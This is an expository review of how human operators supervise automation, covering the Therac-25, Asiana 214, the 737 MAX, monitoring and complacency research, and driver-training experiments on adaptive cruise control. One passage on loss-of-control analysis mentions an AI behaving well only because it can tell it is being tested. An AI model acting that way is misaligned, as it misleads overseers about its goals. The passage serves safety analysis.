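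An operator cannot know that something is true if it is false in another situation that looks identical to them. Moses and Shamo prove that in such a case no set of true rules can supply the missing knowledge. They apply this to the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator entered the treatment data and then edited it so quickly that the machine did not register the change. The screen showed the new values, but the machine treated the patient according to the old ones.

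The screen would have looked the same if the machine had accepted the change, so reading it more carefully could not have revealed the danger. Editing more slowly might have avoided the problem, but an operator who didn't know about the flaw had no reason to slow down. Moses and Shamo propose that the display show when the machine has not yet processed an edit.

Passing this test is only a minimum, because the framework assumes that operators notice and understand what is on the display and draw their conclusions instantly. The test also gives a yes-or-no answer, which doesn't suit limits like the one in heavy rain, where the driver may be unable to tell that the sensor has just failed but can still know that failure has become more likely. Sheridan's measure of calibration, which compares the operator's estimated probabilities with the true ones, suits these cases better.

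### How a wrong model leads to unsafe commands

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson built a method of accident analysis around the same concern, whereas many older methods look for the component that broke. In Leveson's method, a controller, which may be a person or a computer, sends commands to a process and gets feedback from it. The controller chooses commands using a "process model", which represents the state of the process and how it will respond. If this model is wrong, the controller can issue an unsafe command even though every part is working. In a talk on the method, Thomas (2018) gave the example of 102 incidents of unintended acceleration in cars and commented that the system had "operated exactly as designed".

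A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it when it is needed, gives it when it is not, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for the wrong length of time. The Therac-25 operator gave the command to start treatment too early. The command would have been safe after the machine had processed the edit, which the operator believed it had already done.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies Leveson's method to people supervising a system that contains AI. It lists ways the supervisor's process model can be wrong. A supervisor who overestimates the AI may give it a task that is too hard, and one who underestimates it may rely on safeguards designed for a weaker system. The supervisor may also not realise that the AI is now working in conditions unlike those of its training, or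 may believe that testing has established the AI's goals when the AI behaved well only because it could tell it was being tested. The list also includes updates to the AI, which Endsley had warned about.

An operator needs to know what a system can do as well as what it cannot, since an ability the operator did not expect can also make a safeguard useless.

Barrett and colleagues turned their list into prompts for safety analysts and tried them on a hypothetical AI agent that monitors chat conversations for bomb threats. They found the prompts easy to use and many of them relevant. This is weak evidence that the prompts catch hazards an analyst would otherwise miss, because the case was hypothetical and they did not compare their framework with one built on another method.

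### Mode errors

A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same input or situation. A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the machine's current one. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how pilots work with cockpit automation, pointed out that when a machine changes mode by itself, a pilot who has done nothing wrong at the controls can also make an error by failing to notice the change and therefore not stepping in.

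Both kinds are more likely when the pilot's model of the modes is incomplete. Heymann and Degani use the term "automation surprises", from work by Woods, Sarter and Charles Billings, for cases in which operators struggle to understand what an automatic system is doing or how it will respond to their actions. They also cite a 1996 review by Abbott, Slotte and Stimson as evidence that faulty interfaces had contributed to aviation incidents despite the efforts of design teams and certification officials.

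### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flown by Asiana Airlines hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco in clear weather. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), describes a chain of mode changes.

The aircraft was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change", which takes the aircraft to an altitude set on the control panel. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts the engines to keep the chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit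 noticed the change to HOLD.

At 500 feet the aircraft's speed had just fallen to the correct 137 knots, but the engines were still at idle and it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of 700. The crew realized at about 200 feet that they were low and slow. They did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

The pilots expected the autothrottle to restore the speed by itself. Cox, one of the NTSB's investigators on the case, explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that this was usually a reasonable expectation. The 777 had a "wakeup" feature that engaged the autothrottle if the speed stayed below a threshold for one second, but it did not work in HOLD. Robert Sumwalt, a former NTSB chairman writing for Informa Markets, calls it a paradox that an autothrottle the pilot had switched off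 completely would wake up, while one still connected but in HOLD would not.

In Moses and Shamo's terms, the crew's knowledge was unsound. "If the speed gets too low, the autothrottle will add thrust" is false without the words "unless it is in HOLD". Unlike the Therac-25 operator, the pilots had the missing information in front of them. Each pilot's display showed HOLD in green letters, but noticing it would have helped only a pilot who knew what it implied.

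The crew could also have used the flight directors, display aids that show each pilot which way to steer, to return the autothrottle to its speed-keeping mode. With the autopilot off, the autothrottle would have returned to that mode if both flight directors had been off at the same time. The crew switched off one and then the other, but never had both off together. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation on the investigation, the 777 manuals did not mention this reset.

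Many other 777 pilots had the same gap in their knowledge. Cox reports that the manual was unclear about the exception, the training slides left it out, and the simulator session demonstrated the wakeup feature without showing when it would fail. Four years after the crash, Sumwalt asked the captain of another airline's 777 whether the autothrottle would wake up from HOLD, and the captain got it wrong.

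The two accounts differ on what the accident pilot had learned. Sumwalt writes that the ground instructor who taught the pilot's class did not understand the exception. Cox writes that one company instructor had experienced it in flight and taught it to students, including this pilot. If Cox is right, the pilot did not gain a lasting understanding from being told about it once, perhaps because the simulator demonstration was more memorable.

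The NTSB concluded that the pilot's "faulty mental model" of the automation led to the accidental loss of speed control. It also blamed the crew's handling of the descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing, and thought fatigue had probably affected them. Cox stresses that the crew didn't need to understand HOLD to save the flight. The speed was below target for 28 seconds before anyone added thrust, and restoring normal thrust at 500 feet would have let them land safely.

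That is a fair point, but the wrong model also helps to explain the poor monitoring. Sumwalt reports the NTSB's estimate that the pilot flying did not check the airspeed for at least 24 seconds, and someone who believes that the autothrottle is controlling speed has less reason to look. A 2013 review by a US aviation working group, cited by Cox, found more generally that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and might be reluctant to intervene.

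Boeing later changed the autothrottle so that it activates automatically even in HOLD mode. Sumwalt had wanted the NTSB to recommend a redesign but lost the vote three to one. The change made the pilots' simple rule true, so they no longer had to remember the exception.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the Asiana crew, who misunderstood a system they knew about, Boeing 737 MAX pilots had no description of the system involved in two fatal crashes. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

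The MAX tended to pitch its nose up in some conditions, and Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. MCAS acted only when the pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was above a threshold, according to slides published by SINTEF (2020), a Norwegian research institute. MCAS took this angle from a single sensor. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that in both crashes the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down.

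Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, found that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training included information about MCAS, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. The House committee found that Boeing had rejected an indicator light for MCAS. An alert for disagreement between the aircraft's angle sensors might have told pilots that a reading was suspect, but the committee found that it did not work on about 80% of MAX aircraft, according to Business Jet Traveler. The Lion Air pilots therefore had neither a rule about MCAS nor a signal that it was acting. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) describes a series of interactions with the aircraft that the pilots "did not understand or know how to resolve".

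The lack of a description also made it harder for one crew to warn the next, because a pilot who has never heard of a system cannot report that it is misbehaving. The SINTEF slides show that MCAS had acted on the same aircraft's previous flight, the night before the crash. That captain reported only the faults, and mechanics worked on those.

Boeing's design relied on the kind of simplification that Heymann and Degani study. Pilots don't need to know why the nose is dropping if the same response works for every cause and they have time to make it. Boeing followed US guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, or four, according to Business Jet Traveler. However, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in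 a simulator. The Lion Air pilots also took longer than Boeing had assumed, and MCAS kept activating while they tried to work out what was wrong. The KNKT concluded that the assumptions about pilots' responses were incorrect.

A lack of information explains less of the Ethiopian Airlines crash than of the Lion Air crash, because pilots had received emergency guidance after the first accident. But the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft still depended on a single sensor, and its crew had only six minutes between take-off and impact.

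## How knowing a limit lets an operator act before the failure

An operator who knows a system's limits still has to look in the right place, decide whether stepping in is justified, and act in time. The Lion Air pilots ran out of time while still trying to work out what was wrong. Knowing a limit can help with each step, and simple calculations show roughly how much.

### Where the operator looks

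In *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, Moray (1980) reviewed the psychology of monitoring and advised designers to treat the operator as a "single channel" that takes in one source of information at a time. People see detail only at the centre of their gaze, so an operator reading one instrument learns little about the others except that something is moving. A large power station of the time could have thousands of displays and controls.

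The sampling theorem, a result from communication theory, gives how often an observer must look at a continuously varying signal to follow it completely. If the signal's fastest variation repeats W times a second, the observer must look 2W times a second. An operator must therefore check a needle every five seconds if its fastest swing takes ten seconds, but only every 30 seconds if that swing takes a minute.

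Moray describes an experiment in which Senders and colleagues asked people to watch four meters and press a button whenever a reading passed a limit. The needles moved at different speeds. Beginners scanned the meters in various ways, such as clockwise. After several hours of practice, they looked at each meter about as often as the theorem predicts. They had learned how fast each needle moved, even as they became less aware of their eye movements. Another researcher, who did not get this result with a similar task, suggested that people settle into the pattern only when they are working near their limit.

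The theorem does not account for the fact that looking at one thing means not looking at another, or that some failures matter more than others. Moray credits Sheridan with a 1970 model in which the operator predicts from the last look how the process will behave, and each new look carries a penalty. The best time to look again depends on both the prediction and the penalty.

A simplified version for failures shows why limits matter here. Suppose that failures start at random at an average rate of λ per hour, that each hour of unnoticed failure costs H, and that each look costs c. An operator who looks every T hours will notice a failure after T/2 hours on average, so the cost per hour is about

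c/T + λHT/2

The combined burden of checking the system and harm from unnoticed failures is lowest when the operator looks every T = √(2c/(λH)) hours, where c is the burden of one look, λ is the number of failures per hour, and H is the harm from an hour of unnoticed failure. If an hour of unnoticed failure is as bad as 20,000 looks and the system fails once in 100 hours, the operator should look every six minutes. If rain raises the failure rate to once an hour, the operator should look every 36 seconds. An operator who doesn't know that rain raises the failure rate has no reason to change the schedule.

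People do not always find the best interval between checks on their own. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, had participants predict a randomly varying signal and choose when to look at it again, with a penalty for each look and each error. Participants tended to avoid long intervals even when they were best. Checking too often is also a mistake because it takes attention from other work.

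According to Moray, practised operators also direct their eyes largely by habit, using an internal model built up over long experience, and only occasionally take conscious control. A limit they have never encountered won't be part of that habit, so a driver who has only read about it must remember to look deliberately when nothing unusual seems to be happening.

### When a missed failure is complacency

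Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that reliable-seeming automation makes people worse at catching its failures. Forty people worked on a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task, managed the fuel, and had to catch any malfunctions in the aircraft's systems that an automatic routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

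After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or variable. Evidently they could see the failures but missed them when other work competed for their attention. This result is less pessimistic than Bainbridge's warning about half an hour of uneventful watching, though a short laboratory session contains far more failures than a shift at a well-run plant.

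The experiment does not prove complacency, strictly defined as checking less often than the risk warrants. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that even an operator who follows the best possible schedule will miss some failures. In the example above, the operator should look every six minutes in dry weather. A failure that shows on the display for only one minute would then go unseen five times out of six. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often the operator should have looked and then find that the operator looked less often.

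*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to do this for a flight simulation with one automated task, using a model that assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. The best strategy in this model was the same however reliable the automation was, unlike in the simplified example, where more frequent failures call for more frequent looks. When the researchers applied the model to existing data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the others, but they became more efficient over time. Complacency should have made their monitoring worse as their confidence grew, so they may instead have been slow to learn where to look. This conclusion depends on the penalties in the model, since different ones could change the best strategy.

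An operator who checks less often than the known risks warrant may need a reminder to check more, but one who already follows a sensible schedule for the average risk needs to know when the risk is above average.

People may not learn a system's limits just by using it. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (2019), Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues had 96 people monitor three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention about equally among the displays throughout the experiment, and they detected failures about equally well at each level of reliability. Foroughi and colleagues concluded that people by default trust or distrust a whole system instead of judging its parts separately. Participants also failed to catch the automation's misses, which give the operator no prompt to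 check, about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

### How much evidence justifies stepping in

Once the operator is looking in the right place, they have to decide whether what they see is reason enough to intervene. Let F be the cost of a needless intervention, M the cost of a missed failure and p the chance that the system is failing. If the operator intervenes, there is a chance of 1 − p that this was needless, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If the operator does nothing, the expected cost is pM. Intervening is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

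p > F / (F + M)

If a missed failure is 99 times as bad as a needless intervention, the operator should step in whenever the chance of failure is above 1%. Near that threshold, about 99 interventions in 100 may turn out to be needless. The rule assumes that the operator can still prevent the harm and that a justified intervention has no downside of its own.

Now take a system that fails once in 1,000 cases overall. Most of its failures occur under one recognisable condition, such as a stationary queue ahead of a car with adaptive cruise control. The condition is present in only 0.18% of cases, but the system fails in half of them. In all other cases it fails once in 10,000. These are invented figures, chosen so that the total comes to one in 1,000:

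0.0018 × 1/2 + 0.9982 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1/1,000

An operator who knows only the overall rate starts by putting the chance of failure at 0.1%, well below the threshold, and so needs evidence before acting. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is L times as likely when the system is failing as when it is working multiplies the odds of failure by L. The odds start at 1 to 999 and have to reach 1 to 99, so L must be at least 999/99, or about 10.

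An operator who knows about the condition can base the initial estimate of failure on whether it is present. When it is present, the chance of failure is already 50%, and the operator should act without waiting for further signs. When it is absent, the odds of failure are 1 to 9,999, and the evidence must be about 101 times as likely under failure as under normal operation to justify intervening. The informed operator can therefore ignore many small oddities that would justify an intervention by someone who knew only the average failure rate.

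Suppose the car hesitates in a way that is five times as likely when the cruise control has failed as when it is working. The uninformed driver now puts the chance of failure at about 0.5% and does nothing, even if there is a stationary queue ahead and the true chance is 83%. A stronger sign, 20 times as likely under failure, raises this driver's estimate to about 2%, which is enough to make them brake. On an open road, the true chance after that sign would be only 0.2%, so braking would not be justified. The uninformed driver can therefore miss a likely failure or brake unnecessarily, even while using the evidence correctly.

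Over 10,000 cases, the uninformed operator who sees no useful evidence never intervenes and misses ten failures, for a loss of 990F. The informed operator intervenes in the 18 cases where the condition is present, preventing failures in nine and acting needlessly in the other nine. About one failure still occurs in the remaining cases, which brings the total loss to about 108F. Knowing one condition therefore removes almost nine-tenths of the loss.

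The operator's estimate of the failure rate need not be very accurate, as long as it falls on the correct side of the 1% threshold. A driver who thought that the cruise control failed for one stationary queue in ten, instead of one in two, would still do the same thing, but a driver who thought it failed for one in 200 would not. A plain instruction to brake for stationary traffic could therefore be as useful as a table of failure rates.

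The harm from each kind of error is harder to estimate. Braking hard without need on a busy motorway may cause a collision from behind. If a missed failure is only nine times as harmful as a needless intervention, the threshold for intervening rises to 10%. The driver would still intervene for the stationary queue but would need more evidence than before in other cases. Someone deciding whether to stop an AI agent faces the same trade-off, usually without knowing the failure rates.

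### When a system gets worse without warning

These calculations assume the failure rates are known. If a system's reliability falls during use without an alert, the operator has to infer the change from whatever errors they notice.

In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how far an automated aid's reliability has to fall before people report it. They reanalysed an experiment in which 60 participants used an aid to look for scratches on smartphone screens. In each of 12 scenarios, participants first saw at least 60 trials in which the aid was either 75% or 90% reliable. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or was five or ten percentage points lower. Participants checked every answer and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought the aid had become less reliable overall.

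The researchers then calculated the loss at which half of people would have pressed the button. After 100 trials, that loss was about 2.5 points for the aid that began at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that began at 90%. After 20 trials, it was about 18 and 16 points, respectively. The 20-trial figures are extrapolations, because the largest loss in the experiment was ten points, but they show that people had little chance of noticing a moderate change quickly.

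Tan and colleagues suggest that high initial reliability makes people more likely to dismiss early errors as chance. Moray had noted a similar tendency in older research, in which early events influenced people too much and later evidence failed to change their minds. Participants with the more reliable aid were also less ready to report any failure, which partly explains why they reported fewer real losses of reliability. In Tan and colleagues' fitted model, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of reporting a failure within 100 trials when the aid's reliability stayed at 75%, and about a 9% chance when it stayed at 90%. When reliability fell by five percentage points, the chances were about 68% and 55%. Participants with the more reliable aid were still better at distinguishing a real loss from no loss.

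Changes in reliability are also hard to detect for statistical reasons. An aid that is 90% reliable makes an average of ten errors in 100 trials, and the number commonly varies by three in either direction by chance. A drop to 85% adds only five errors on average, so even someone who remembered every answer could not be sure that anything had changed. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), 20 participants were also poor at detecting changes in a robot's reliability.

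The rarer a system's failures are, the harder it is for an operator to notice that it has become less reliable. If a system that fails once in 1,000 cases starts to fail twice as often, there is about a 14% chance that the next 1,000 cases will contain no failure, so even an operator who watches perfectly could see nothing wrong. An operator who knows that a software update or a worn sensor is likely to reduce reliability can become more careful immediately, instead of waiting for enough failures to prove it.

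Tan and colleagues recommend displays that summarise the system's recent performance, so that people can see scattered errors as a trend. They also recommend training people to recognise a gradual loss of reliability. Their experiment did not test either recommendation.

### How much time is left

Waiting for evidence takes time, and the operator may not have it. Consider a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on adaptive cruise control. A stationary queue comes into view 150 metres ahead, and the system has not detected it. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the driver first waits for w seconds, the distance needed to stop is

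v(w + r) + v²/2a

where v is the speed, r the reaction time and a the braking rate.

A driver who knows that the system may not respond to stationary vehicles starts to react as soon as the queue appears. The car travels 45 metres while the driver reacts and 75 metres while braking, and stops 30 metres short of the queue.

Another driver has the same reactions and brakes just as hard, but waits two seconds to see whether the car will slow down. This uses up 60 metres, and the reaction uses another 45. The driver begins to brake 45 metres from the queue and hits it at

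√(30² − 2 × 6 × 45) ≈ 19 m/s

or about 68 km/h. The longest this driver could have waited without a collision is one second.

After two seconds, the second driver has good evidence that the system has failed and is right to brake, but it is too late to stop. Moray's review found that people generally wait too long to decide when information arrives bit by bit, so a driver who does not expect trouble may well wait longer than the evidence requires.

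A driver who knows about the limit can also gain time by slowing down before the queue appears. Suppose they slow to 25 m/s before the brow of a hill. Even if they wait two seconds before braking, they need only about 140 metres to stop, which leaves them about ten metres short of the queue. Slowing down delays the driver a little on every hill, including the many with no queue beyond them, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the same trade-off as any other intervention.

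The example assumes that the driver is watching the road and recognises the queue. It also gives both drivers the same reaction time, although a driver who expects to brake may react sooner. If the queue were first visible at 100 metres, even the informed driver would hit it at about 15 m/s, and only slowing down before it came into view would help. Some limits leave even less time, which is why Bainbridge wanted reliable automatic responses to failures that unfold within seconds.

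### Knowing when to worry, or worrying all the time

Operators can also catch more failures by becoming more suspicious of everything. This is a different change from learning which situations are risky, and signal detection theory provides a way to tell them apart. The theory separates how well a person can distinguish failures from normal operation, called sensitivity, from how much evidence the person wants before responding. A common measure of sensitivity is

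d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where h is the share of failures in which the operator intervenes and f is the share of normal cases in which the operator intervenes. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If an operator intervenes in 10% of failures and 10% of normal cases, d′ is zero, because the interventions have nothing to do with whether the system is failing.

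An operator who becomes warier without learning anything new raises both h and f, but d′ stays the same. An operator who learns to recognise a risky condition can raise h without raising f much. The table compares these operators using the invented system above, which fails ten times in 10,000 cases. The two operators who judge only from the system's behaviour both have a d′ of 2, but differ in how much evidence they want.

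| Operator | Failures caught, out of 10 | Needless interventions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 0 | 0 | 990F |
| Judges from the system's behaviour, cautiously | 5 | 227 | 722F |
| Judges from the system's behaviour, more warily | 8.4 | 1,585 | 1,742F |
| Intervenes only under the known risky condition | 9 | 9 | 108F |
| Always intervenes | 10 | 9,990 | 9,990F |

The warier operator catches three or four more failures than the cautious one but also intervenes needlessly more than 1,300 additional times. In practice such an operator would probably stop using the system. The operator who knows the condition outperforms both without watching the system's behaviour, and could do better still by watching it too.

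If researchers counted only the failures people catch, the warier operator would rank far above the cautious one. To find out whether people have learned a limit, researchers also need to measure what people do when the system is working.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, make a similar distinction about trust. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They also describe its "resolution", which is how finely it follows differences in the automation's capability, and its "specificity", which is whether it attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the whole system. Foroughi and colleagues' participants watched a 70% reliable display no more closely than a 95% reliable one, so they showed little specificity in how they divided their attention.

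Trust is calibrated, in the sense that matters for avoiding danger, when the operator relies on the system more in situations where it performs well and less where it performs poorly. Knowing the average failure rate is not enough for this. The uninformed operator in the worked example correctly believes that the system fails once in 1,000 cases, but that figure understates the risk 500-fold under the bad condition and overstates it tenfold everywhere else.

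Too much and too little trust both cause harm. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew relied on the automatic navigation while the ship was off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost the benefits. A general warning not to trust automation might have helped on the ship, but it would have made things worse in the mills. Advice about the conditions in which a system fails is useful in both places, because operators also learn from it when they can leave the system alone.

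### Does telling people about reliability help?

People do adjust to an aid's reliability when they get enough feedback. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people checked an automatic aid's recommendations less often when the aid was more accurate, whether or not it had raised an alarm. Schuler then ran a laboratory experiment in which five groups of 25 people looked for threats in images with an aid's help while also doing a tracking task. Participants learned from the result of each trial, and their behaviour moved towards the strategy Schuler had calculated to be best. They also accepted some loss of accuracy in finding threats so they could give tracking more attention, which again looks more like a trade-off than neglect.

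Schuler also compared people who knew in advance how likely the aid was to be right with people who did not. Those with the information adjusted slightly faster. The benefit was small, perhaps because the others could soon learn the aid's accuracy from feedback. Operators of a system that fails once in 1,000 cases see too few failures to learn this way, so advance information might help them more. The information in Schuler's study described the aid's overall accuracy but did not identify the situations in which it was likely to be wrong.

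Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, studied automation whose reliability depended on the situation. People were more likely to monitor highly reliable automation poorly when they had no explanation for how it behaved. This fits the idea that people monitor better when they know why and when an aid will fail. However, an explanation also reminds people that the aid can fail, which could make them more watchful in every situation.

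Bowden and colleagues (2023) came closer to isolating the effect of knowledge in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*. Their participants did a simulated air traffic control task with automation that detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft. The automation failed only once, so participants could not learn its reliability from earlier failures. The researchers changed only what participants expected. They told participants that reliability was either constant or variable, and the failure came when participants expected reliability to be either high or low.

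Participants were better at detecting the failure when they expected low reliability. They trusted the automation more when they expected high reliability, and their trust grew as they worked without seeing it fail. Telling people what reliability to expect was therefore enough to change how well they monitored a system that had not yet failed. This matters because real operators may go for years without seeing a particular failure.

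It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from participants distinguishing risky periods from safe ones. Someone who expected low reliability throughout could have caught the failure by being warier the whole time. Participants who expected reliability to vary had a reason to concentrate on the risky periods, but each faced only one failure, too few to measure how well any individual made the distinction. Participants also used their instructions soon after receiving them, whereas a driver may have to recall a limit months after reading about it. Driving-simulator experiments on teaching limits have had mixed results.

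## Experiments on teaching drivers the limits of their cars

Many owners of cars with adaptive cruise control do not know the system's limits. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, surveyed 370 owners and found that 72% were unaware of the manufacturers' warnings about these limits. In a research note, NHTSA called some misunderstandings alarming, such as the belief that the system will help avoid a collision with a stopped vehicle.

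Moeckli, Brown and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Cruise Control Interface Requirements on the National Advanced Driving Simulator*, tested 24 people who already used adaptive cruise control in their own cars. Only two knew that it did not detect stopped vehicles. Eighteen expected it to slow down or stop for one, and four did not know what it would do. When a stopped vehicle appeared in the simulator, most of the drivers who expected the car to respond still switched off the cruise control and slowed down themselves.

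One of the two drivers who knew about the limit still had a near collision. This driver saw the stopped vehicle and tried to slow down using the cruise control, but misjudged how much time was left and took over too late. While reviewing the video afterwards, the driver was confident of being able to take over in time and did not notice the mistake. Two drivers are too few to tell whether knowing the limit helps.

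The drivers were also good at telling when the car ahead was braking dangerously. They responded in 67 of 71 critical events and in 15 of 72 events that needed no response, which gives a d′ of about 2.4. They could see what the car ahead was doing, so they needed little knowledge of the system, but knowing its limits should matter more when the danger is harder to see.

### Well-informed and poorly informed drivers

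*The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance* (Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, 2020) compared two groups of 39 drivers in a University of Iowa simulator with a full car cab and a wraparound screen. Both groups saw slides on how to switch the cruise control on and off and set its speed. The well-informed group's slides also described the situations in which the system might fail. During a 20-minute practice drive, a researcher gave this group fuller answers to questions, explaining, for example, that the radar may be late to detect a merging vehicle.

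The well-informed group then averaged 93% on a knowledge test, and the other group 66%. Most of the difference was in questions about limits, where the groups averaged 92% and 47%, compared with 94% and 79% on questions about what the system does. Yet 36 of the 39 poorly informed drivers felt the session had improved their knowledge of the system's functions and limits. Drivers who have learned to work the controls may not realise how much they still don't know about the system.

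The drivers then spent about 40 minutes on a simulated highway, where they all met six events in the same order. In most of these events, traffic in the next lane made it hard to swerve. The table lists the four events that tested whether drivers would take over.

| Event | What the cruise control did | Who was more likely to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead changes lanes, revealing a slow motorcycle | Did not detect the motorcycle, and sped up | Well-informed drivers |
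| The car ahead drifts towards the hard shoulder | Stopped detecting the car, and sped up | Neither group |
| The car ahead changes lanes, revealing roadworks | Did not detect the roadworks | Neither group; nearly everyone did |
| The car ahead changes lanes, revealing a vehicle at 30 mph | Detected the vehicle, and slowed down | Well-informed drivers |

A fifth event, in which a faster car merged ahead, needed no action. The researchers left out the sixth, a slow lorry on a curve, because the cruise control behaved inconsistently.

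In the three events where the cruise control failed to detect something, well-informed drivers who switched it off tended to do so sooner and kept further from the hazard. The difference in distance was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the difference in time was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), a research charity that sponsored the work, reports in its summary that drivers with higher test scores switched it off faster. When the cruise control did detect the slow vehicle, the groups took about the same time.

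Poorly informed drivers had five collisions and well-informed drivers had three. Seven of the eight were with the motorcycle, and in the other a well-informed driver hit the drifting car. With so few collisions, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

Knowing the limits therefore had a more consistent effect on how early drivers acted than on whether they acted. The roadworks may have been so obvious that drivers didn't need to know about the radar to respond. The motorcycle was a better test, because drivers could reasonably expect the car to treat it like any other vehicle.

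Some of the benefit could have come from general wariness, since well-informed drivers were more likely to take over even when the cruise control had detected the slow vehicle. However, taking over was sensible because they were closing on the vehicle fast and could not be sure that their own car would brake enough. Wariness alone should also have made them more likely to switch off the cruise control when the car ahead drifted, but they were not.

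A more serious problem is that the researchers did not assign drivers to the groups at random. They gave 231 people a four-question quiz, put those with no more than one correct answer in the poorly informed group and those with at least three in the well-informed group, and excluded everyone who got two right. Eighteen of the 39 well-informed drivers had used adaptive cruise control before, compared with three of the 39 poorly informed drivers. In its summary, the foundation credits the large differences to a "modest amount of information", but experience or an interest in cars could also have caused them. The experiment is fairly good evidence that drivers who know the limits respond better, but much weaker evidence that teaching drivers the limits improves their responses.

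### Better test scores without better decisions

Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding*, randomly assigned drivers in two experiments at Pennsylvania State University, each with 60 drivers. They taught drivers about adaptive cruise control; lane-keeping assistance, which steers the car back when it starts to drift out of its lane; and partial automation, which combines cruise control with continuous steering.

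In the first experiment, everyone watched a video that explained the controls and the conditions in which each system is unreliable, such as bad weather, poor light and sharp curves. One group had only this basic training. A second group also learned about drivers' mistakes, such as trusting the system too much or losing track of the traffic. The third group took a knowledge test before the video, saw the correct answers and discussed their errors with a researcher. Average scores on adaptive cruise control rose from 70% to 82% with basic training, from 75% to 86% with the lesson on drivers' mistakes, and from 62% to 91% with feedback.

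The drivers then went through nine short scenarios in a simulator, where they were told to switch a system off when it reached its limits. Each group made the correct decision in 68% to 72% of cases. Feedback had raised scores the most, but it did not lead to significantly better or faster decisions than the other training. The group taught about drivers' mistakes did hold a steadier position in the lane.

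The scenario affected drivers' decisions far more than the training did. In heavy traffic, 98% of drivers made the correct decision, compared with 48% where the lane markings had faded and 43% in a dark tunnel. In two scenarios where the system was within its limits, 22% and 42% of drivers made the opposite mistake and turned it off.

The second experiment compared video training with training in a real car, and watching with practising. Participants trained in the car went round a one-mile test track with a sharp curve and a mock work zone. In-car training improved participants' knowledge more than video training did, but neither the setting nor practising had a significant effect on their decisions.

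Zhang, Kim and Brennan suggest that in-car training may have helped in situations like those on the track. Their counts support this for a sharp curve with partial automation, where 29 of the 30 people trained in the car decided correctly, compared with 23 of the 30 trained by video. But the two groups did about equally well on a sharp curve with adaptive cruise control (18 correct with in-car training, 19 with video) and in a construction zone (18 with in-car training, 17 with video).

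These trained drivers had 28 collisions in 540 trials. Twelve happened on the sharp curve with adaptive cruise control, where one driver in five crashed even though every group had averaged at least 85% on the knowledge test for that system. The researchers thought that most of these drivers had either not anticipated the curve or not realised that the cruise control wouldn't slow down for it.

Another eight collisions happened in heavy traffic, the only scenario in which the researchers made a system fail. Of the 60 drivers in that scenario, 54 made the correct decision, so at least two crashed despite deciding correctly. Some drivers had switched the system off too late to brake in time.

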